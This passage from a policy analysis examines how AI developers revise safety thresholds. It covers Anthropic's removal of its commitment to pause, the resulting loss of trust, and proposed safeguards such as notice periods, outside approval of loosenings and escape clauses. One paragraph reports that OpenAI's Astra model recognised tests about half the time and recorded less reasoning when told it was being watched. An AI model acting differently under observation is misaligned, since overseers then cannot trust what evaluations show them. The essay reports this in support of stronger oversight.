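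Anthropic repeated the promise to other audiences. When it announced the policy, it said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind (Anthropic 2023). In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. As late as March 2025, Anthropic summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

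The defence is that Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy, so nobody who read the whole text could have thought the wording was permanent. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the commitments "our current best guess" and predicted that course correction would almost certainly be necessary. The policy set out a procedure for changes, and Anthropic has not obviously departed from it.

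However, Anthropic also told readers to expect most changes to be "incremental", such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. If a test proved too cautious, staff could design a better one, but they had to update the policy before they resumed training. Anthropic mentioned a substantial loosening only in the emergency clause described earlier, which also required it to consult governments. Version 3.0 was neither incremental nor a response to an emergency. Although "most" left room for a larger change, a reader in 2023 had little reason to expect Anthropic to remove the general promise to pause.

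Anthropic employees made the policy sound even firmer. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not reading the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

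People further from the company understood the policy in much the same way. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said it meant that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, and Thomas also thought critics were taking them out of context. But a critic who asks when a company will pause presumably wants to know what it will do, and a clear line only partly answers that if the company can move it.

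Karnofsky has a better defence, because he did not describe the policy as ironclad. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky's statements to him were clear and consistent. Karnofsky says he always expected fundamental changes, since the first version of a new kind of policy is usually bad. He also says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and he wishes the original policy had given less of an impression of unilateral commitments.

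Thomas's concession is the most useful because he supports version 3.0 and still works at Anthropic. He said that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own. He added that no version of the policy had explained exactly what a "commitment" was or what would happen if Anthropic broke one.

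Anthropic did not breach the policy, since it was free to change it and followed its own procedure. But the policy was still a promise, even though Anthropic could amend it. The text allowed Anthropic to correct the rules as it learned more about the risks, and some of its reasons for version 3.0 were based on what it had learned. Its main reason, however, was that competitors were not holding back, and Anthropic had told readers in the 2023 footnote not to expect a change for that reason. The change therefore disappointed an expectation that Anthropic had encouraged and benefited from.

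Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that those benefits were considerable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the firmer reading to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

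### Reactions to version 3.0

Many people who commented on version 3.0 said they now trusted Anthropic less. thezvi concluded that the company no longer had commitments, "only statements of intent", and asked its employees to stop using the word "committed". Habryka made the same request after Thomas described Anthropic as committed to reporting on its internal models. The revision directly hurt Anthropic's credibility, since critics extended their doubts about the old promises to new ones that it had not broken.

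Some of them had already been disappointed once. Ruben Bloom said that in 2022 Anthropic employees justified their work to him by saying the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company abandoned that idea, employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. In the example above, an observer with this history would be at about 9%. Bloom heard the first assurance in private conversations, and it never appeared as a formal commitment, but he had relied on it in much the same way.

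Others had little confidence in the policy to begin with, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, who said he had never believed in it. Several people who disliked the broken promise still supported dropping it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for having made it.

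Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the revision but became more positive after studying the new Risk Reports and Roadmap. They thought Anthropic could rebuild trust by following through on the new policy. They were more worried about other companies. By their count, eleven had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their promises without adding any of the new reporting. If so, Anthropic's revision could make such frameworks less credible in general.

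None of this measures how much credibility Anthropic lost. The people thezvi quotes are not a representative sample of any of the four audiences. Most have followed AI safety for years, many know each other, and people content with the change had less reason to write about it. Some had predicted that Anthropic would back down, which gave them a reason to call the change a betrayal. People can also say they have lost trust without acting on it. Better evidence would come from decisions, such as whether safety researchers turned down jobs at Anthropic or whether rivals stopped matching its commitments.

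thezvi publicly promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Eight months later, Anthropic halted general releases. Whether this meets his condition will depend on how long the halt lasts and what it costs the company. A costly pause that no rule required would be good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety. It would do less to restore confidence in the company's written commitments, because outsiders still couldn't use them to predict when it would pause again.

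### Whether developers keep their commitments

Yudkowsky claimed much more broadly that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. The cases described earlier don't support a claim that strong. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and, although it changed the security standard late, it had built most of what it promised.

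Those cases can't establish a rate either. Of the fourteen changes and disputes classified earlier, seven loosened a rule, two tightened one, and the other five are disputed or hard to compare. They are on the list because somebody documented or complained about them, and people rarely report on a company that does what it said it would.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen companies that had made eight commitments to the American government in 2023, on subjects such as testing, security and research. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored every company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

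These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, while one that described weak security in detail might do well. The study shows that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word, which is a reason for low credibility, but it doesn't measure credibility as defined here. The 2023 commitments had no capability thresholds, and few of them would have forced a company to delay a valuable product.

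Surveys of trust are less specific still. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 5,400 American adults and 1,000 AI experts in the second half of 2024. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts, many of whom work in the industry, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew did not ask about safety frameworks, and it surveyed people before most of the revisions discussed here. Its figures could serve as a baseline, but a later fall in confidence would have many possible causes, including the breaches of 2026.

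A better study would list every threshold a group of developers had published by a certain date, record which ones their models later reached, and check what each developer then did. It would count kept promises as well as broken ones, and report separately on those that required a sacrifice to keep. The sample would still be small, because few models have reached a threshold that required one.

### The cost of keeping a bad rule

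Refusing to revise can also damage credibility. If everyone knows a rule is mistaken, no one expects the company to follow it when it matters, and keeping it in the policy gives people reason to doubt the other rules. Williams and Freund argue on these grounds that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments it won't follow in practice.

Economists have found a similar effect with exchange rates. Drazen and Masson, in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, consider a government that has promised not to devalue its currency but will do so if unemployment gets too high. Defending the currency shows that the government is tough. But if the defence raises unemployment and unemployment tends to persist, the government is more likely to devalue later. Holding firm can therefore make the promise less credible. A developer that kept an expensive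 rule until it was short of money and far behind its rivals might have the same problem, because outsiders would think better of its intentions but doubt that it could afford to keep the rule for another year.

A promise can also fail because nobody could have kept it. Neut and Velasco point out in *Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* that governments sometimes default on their debts because they have no alternative. When that is possible, appointing a stricter policymaker need not make the promise to repay more credible, since even a strict policymaker may lack the money. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's security goals for ASL-4 were a promise of this kind.

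The last row of the table suggests that dropping such a promise should lower confidence only slightly, from 60% to 57% if an evidence-led developer would drop it 80% of the time and an opportunist 90%. But this applies to only part of version 3.0. Anthropic could not build the strongest security on demand, but it could have paused while it lacked that security. Karnofsky's objections to a pause are reasons not to want to keep a promise, rather than reasons it couldn't be kept.

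Judging a company leniently for dropping an impossible promise also ignores the people who believed the promise. Between 2023 and 2026, some of them took jobs at Anthropic, defended it or pressed less hard for regulation because they thought the company would stop. thezvi argues that a company should answer for making a promise it was bound to break, even if breaking it was the right decision. On that view, Anthropic should not have had much of the credibility it lost in February 2026.

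## Rules for changing a threshold

A developer can't sensibly promise never to change a threshold, but it can promise to follow a set procedure when it does. If Anthropic had written in 2023 that removing its promise to pause would require six months' notice and the consent of its outside trustees, people deciding whether to work there or defend the company in public would have known better how far to rely on that promise. But rules that slow a self-serving revision usually slow a well-founded one too.

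### Reviews, reasons and notice

Developers tend to re-examine a threshold when it is about to delay them, so even honest reviews can leave the rules too lax overall. A scheduled review corrects for this by covering every threshold, including those that no model has come near. In the earlier example of 100 thresholds, half too strict and half too lax, honest reviewers who examined all 100 would loosen 50 and tighten 50. OpenAI has promised to assess its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for legal purposes, at least once every 12 months. Anthropic commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but its policy sets no date for reviewing the thresholds themselves. A scheduled review has drawbacks, since it may fall just before a major release and it takes up staff time on rules that nobody has a reason to change.

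Published reasons let outsiders judge a revision, provided they can find the revision. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first writing the ASL-4 warning tests it had promised in 2023. Anthropic had dropped that promise seven weeks earlier, in an amendment whose summary did not mention the removal. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although Anthropic's changelog lists the decision under March 2025. A useful log therefore has to list what a revision removes as well as what it adds. It could also give the latest test results under both the old and the new wording. However, published reasons may reveal confidential information, and a company that must defend every edit may choose vaguer wording that it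 can reinterpret without another edit.

Anthropic has stricter rules for changing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap than for changing its thresholds. It keeps old Roadmaps online, reports changed and missed goals in its next Risk Report, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it could not achieve it. Lowering a requirement because a company isn't ready is the kind of relaxation that most discourages preparation, and this last commitment addresses it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, and replaced the goal of launching ambitious security projects with more detailed goals for the projects under way. These updates were uncontroversial, so it's too early to tell whether Anthropic will keep the commitment when it is about to miss an important goal.

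Notice before a change takes effect would give employees and outside assessors time to find mistakes. They may currently get none, because Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days afterwards to publish a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework. A notice period also keeps the old rule in force, even if it is faulty. That is tolerable if the rule is too strict but dangerous if it is too lax, so it makes sense to require notice only for changes that loosen a rule.

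A related rule would keep the old threshold in force for any model already under test, so that nobody could fit the threshold to the results. Developers test models throughout training, so the rule needs a clear starting point, such as the first time staff run the threshold's tests on any version of the model. A developer could then run a token test on several models just before the threshold is tightened, to keep them under the weaker one. Applying the stricter of the old and new thresholds would prevent that. The drawback is that one more model would have to comply with a rule its developer now thinks is mistaken.

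### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

Since a threshold that is too lax can do much more harm than one that is too strict, a developer could let managers tighten a rule at once but require notice and wider approval to loosen it. However, it can be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Several of the fourteen changes and disputes classified earlier could not be ranked by strictness, and a company that tightened some parts of a rule and loosened others would naturally describe the revision as a clarification.

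Under one test, a revision counts as a tightening only if the new threshold covers every model the old one covered, with safeguards at least as strong for each. By this test, Anthropic's July 2026 rewording of its automated-research threshold was a loosening. So was its May 2026 rewording of the novel-weapons threshold, although the new wording also covers some models the old wording left out. A developer could adopt the improved part of a revision at once and keep the old wording in force alongside it until somebody approved the rest.

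Making thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten can discourage good rules. Karnofsky has said he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known how people would treat any loosening. That concern is stronger if loosening is also formally difficult, because a company might avoid tightening a rule that it couldn't easily relax later. Developers could instead tighten a rule for a fixed period, after which the stricter version lapses unless the company renews it. People would know from the start that it was an experiment, so fewer would be disappointed when it expired.

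### Early warnings

An early-warning threshold is set below the main threshold and triggers preparation, such as writing the safeguard standard. It addresses the failure at OpenAI, which had not decided how to respond to a Critical model before one existed.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pairing each dangerous capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, a limit eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Because limit evals are slow and expensive, developers would mostly use cheaper tests, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Passing a cheaper test would be a warning, which the developer could dispute by running the limit eval. This would also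 limit revisions, because a developer could replace a cheaper test only with one that still predicted the result of the limit eval.

A warning must come early enough for the safeguard to be ready before a model reaches the threshold, so the right warning level depends on how fast models improve. If a capability score rises by one point a month and a safeguard takes a year to build, the warning level should be at least 12 points below the threshold. If progress then doubles in speed, those 12 points give only six months, which is less time than Anthropic needed for ASL-3. A warning based on last year's rate of progress may therefore come too late when progress accelerates, which is the situation the automated-research threshold is meant to detect. But a lower warning level produces more false alarms, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

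Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet done so.

### Who can refuse a change

Companies and legislators have done far more to make developers disclose threshold revisions than to give anyone the power to block a revision. The table compares the main rules.

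| Rule | Regular review | Disclosure of a change | Who can refuse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yearly outside check of procedure only | New text and log by the effective date | The board, which has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months | Log with reasons within 30 days of a material update | Nobody named; staff present material updates to two board-level bodies "for oversight" |
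| California's SB 53 | At least yearly | Modified framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yearly | Much as in California | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate | Log with reasons; unredacted text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Nobody |

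Anthropic's board can refuse a change to a threshold, but it is part of the company. The Trust is more independent. It can reject external reviewers and some Risk Reports, but Anthropic only has to consult it about the thresholds those reports apply. The Trust also elects some of the directors, so its objections could still influence the board. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and several senior executives may propose an update to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process.

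California's law also requires developers to describe the criteria that would lead them to update their frameworks. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can be penalized for hiding a change or breaking the framework in force, but not for publishing a weak justification. The European rules go further. Although the Code itself is voluntary and the European Commission can't veto a change to a company's framework, the AI Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw the model that the change was meant to allow. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

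The legal duties may also cover the wrong document. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so the law does not clearly require it to justify a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi complains that the company has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has two documents. The highest cyber tier in its Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework includes the instruction to halt development. OpenAI could probably delete that instruction without having to publish its reasons, although it says the two documents together describe its practices, and a regulator might hold it to that.

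Outside approval of a loosening would fill this gap. The main problem is that the approver may know less than the developer, or depend on it for access and income. An approver is also more likely to be blamed for an accident than for a needless delay, so it might refuse good revisions. But if outsiders can only assess, the developer can ignore them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to go ahead, since it had other evidence and had restricted access to the riskiest functions, but nobody outside the company had the authority to ask for more evidence.

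### Changes planned before a trial begins

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar temptation for decades. Each drug trial has a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the drug worked. After seeing the data, researchers may instead report another outcome that looks better. By convention, a trial accepts a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and report whichever succeeds, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

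*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the original plans of 102 Danish trials with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, researchers had changed, added or left out at least one primary outcome. They were more likely to report outcomes in full when the results were statistically significant. When Chan's team asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, 86% of those who replied denied that there were any, despite the evidence in their own plans.

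The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) allows researchers to change a trial based on incoming data if they planned the changes beforehand. They might stop early if the drug clearly works, or enrol more patients if the results are uncertain. They use a stricter standard of evidence because repeated checks make a false success more likely. Checking the results twice, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false success to about 8%. Requiring roughly the 2.9% level at each check keeps the overall chance at 5%. An independent committee usually sees the interim results, but the company running the trial does not.

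AI developers could partly copy each of these practices. A developer that knows its tests will saturate can name the replacement test in advance, and treat its models as having crossed the threshold until that test is ready. It can ask people who haven't seen the next model's scores to write any new definition, although the staff who understand a threshold best often run its tests. It could also accept a restriction, such as a larger safety margin, in exchange for the right to revise a threshold between scheduled reviews.

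The statistics of drug trials apply less well to AI deployment. A trial has hundreds of patients and a known error rate, whereas a developer judges one new model at a time against dangers it may not have thought of. Drug companies also face a regulator that can reject the drug. Developers can't plan for every danger, so they need some way to make unplanned changes, preferably one that is slower and more public than the planned route.

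Experience with trial registries suggests that disclosure alone has limited effects. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans or protocols and found discrepancies in 58. They wrote to the journals about each one, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration made it possible to detect switched outcomes, but somebody still had to look for them, and the journals often did not act. A changelog of threshold revisions also depends on people checking it and acting on what they find.

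### An escape clause with a price

Developers often justify flexibility by saying that an emergency might make a rule harmful. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) examines how to allow for emergencies without losing the benefits of a rule. In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about low inflation than the government does. The government can overrule the banker, but only by accepting a penalty fixed beforehand. The best penalty is large enough to prevent interference in ordinary times, because nobody would believe the promise of low inflation if the government could overrule the banker freely. It is also small enough to allow overruling in a crisis such as a severe recession, when the banker might otherwise keep policy too tight.

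The earlier example of a company and a rule-setter shows how this could work for AI. If the company is unready, delay costs it 100 and release costs outsiders 80, so the rule-setter gains 20 by relaxing the rule. Suppose each use of the escape clause costs the rule-setter 50. It no longer relaxes the rule in the ordinary case, because 20 is less than 50. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a delay would cost 300, perhaps because hospitals urgently need the model to defend their networks against an attack. The rule-setter then uses the clause, because relaxing the rule gains it 220. The company still expects to wait in the other 95% of cases if it is unready, so it prepares, which costs 40 and saves it 0.6 × 0.95 × 100 = 57 in expected delay.

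Rules could require an outside investigation, a public hearing or an automatic expiry date whenever a threshold is relaxed. The Bank of England Act 1998, for example, lets the Treasury take over interest-rate decisions in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it, and after three months in any case. OpenAI's clause for reckless competitors has weaker conditions. The company must disclose that it is using the clause, but it needs no approval and the relaxation has no end date.

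Lohmann also found that in her model the government never overrules the banker. When a shock is large, the banker gives way just enough to make overruling not worthwhile. An escape clause may therefore affect decisions even if it is never used. OpenAI has apparently never invoked its clause, but competitors' weak safeguards may still have influenced what its advisers consider sufficient.

Her model depends on two separate parties and a penalty that one of them can't avoid. A developer that writes the clause, decides whether the emergency exists and sets its own penalty can also lower that penalty. The comparison works better for a company that hands the decision to its trustees or a regulator.

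### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic separately proposed industry-wide limits. OpenAI suggested limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can reliably follow what the model is doing (monitorability). The limits would "evolve" as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow.

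OpenAI expects its proposed limits mostly to rise. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that "these limits can increase over time". Like an adaptive trial, the proposal provides for rule changes from the start, but OpenAI has not stated what result would justify each change. Developers' confidence is a poor trigger because it can rise without any new evidence, particularly when they have a model waiting for release. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) links the plan to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on the specific improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. That is closer to a planned revision because outsiders could check whether the improvements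 had happened.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A model could become much more capable through better reasoning without crossing a perplexity threshold. Developers would then need to revise the measure, and whoever decided how to revise it would in effect set the threshold.

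Amodei's essay of the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation, and gives more of the decisions to government. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
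- A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- After a large advance in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
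- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability level without matching safety and security standards.

The fifth principle is a capability threshold overseen by a regulator. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes it in similar terms. A company could still rewrite its own policy, but that would not change the legal requirement.

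Neither proposal fully settles who would decide whether to loosen a threshold. OpenAI says that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it names no body to make or enforce that decision. If the companies agreed on the limits among themselves, each would have a commercial interest in raising them. Under Amodei's plan, the regulator or Congress would presumably decide, which is an improvement because neither would own the model. But governments also change their minds under pressure, and Anthropic had complained in February that Washington's attention had moved to competitiveness. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would help because California could keep its own threshold if the federal government relaxed one.

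Critics disagree about whether this is enough. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay in September by arguing that bank regulators are effective because they are backed by serious government penalties, which voluntary monitors lack. The November proposals partly address his objection by giving authorities the power to block models. thezvi supports the principles but notes that the major laboratories already test their models, and asks how a test or an audit would be enforced. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Only Congress could loosen a statutory ban, which would make the threshold about as hard to revise as one can be, and a badly written definition equally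 hard to correct.

### Anthropic's training delay

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay gives staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If that work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic plans to wait longer. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

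Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to require.

Both measures make the requirements stricter, and no rule obliged Anthropic to adopt them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is sufficient. The newsletter also points out that the delay was not new, since Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. As Tech Trenches accepts, the filing supports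 the claim that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection that Anthropic alone decides is stronger. Anthropic could meet it by publishing the conditions for starting in January and asking its embedded evaluators to confirm that it had met them. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it started because the safeguards were ready or because it was under pressure to start. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic draws the line between capability research and safety research.

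### Three devices applied to three cases

The table applies three of these devices to Anthropic's revisions and to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical. "Outside approval" here means a body independent of the developer must agree to any loosening and to any claim that a newly written standard has been met.

| Case | Old rule stays for models under test | Outside approval | Early-warning threshold |
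|---|---|---|---|
| Insider exclusion, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard, which covered more insiders. Anthropic would have had to show that it did, delay the release or admit a breach. | The approver could have asked whether existing security met the older standard, and what would happen if one insider published the weights. It might still have agreed. | Anthropic might have settled the question about insiders months earlier, when the answer looked less convenient. The effect is uncertain, because it had already been preparing for ASL-3 since 2024. |
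| Automated-research rewording, July 2026 | The August report would have judged the models already under test by the April wording. The verdict would probably have been the same, since Anthropic put the acceleration just below two. | The change would have counted as a loosening. A reviewer with access to the private estimates could have made Anthropic disclose how close it was before agreeing. | A warning at 1.5 times the normal rate would already have been crossed on Anthropic's own estimate, so some safeguards would have been due before anyone had to decide whether the figure was really two. |
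| Astra designation, August–September 2026 | Little direct effect, because OpenAI was filling a gap rather than replacing a standard. The 2025 halt would have remained the default, but its starting date would still have been open to dispute. | Somebody other than OpenAI would have decided whether the new requirements were sufficient before OpenAI resumed its largest training run. | If the High rating in February had triggered work on a Critical standard, OpenAI could have had one in place before August, and outsiders could have compared Astra with it. |
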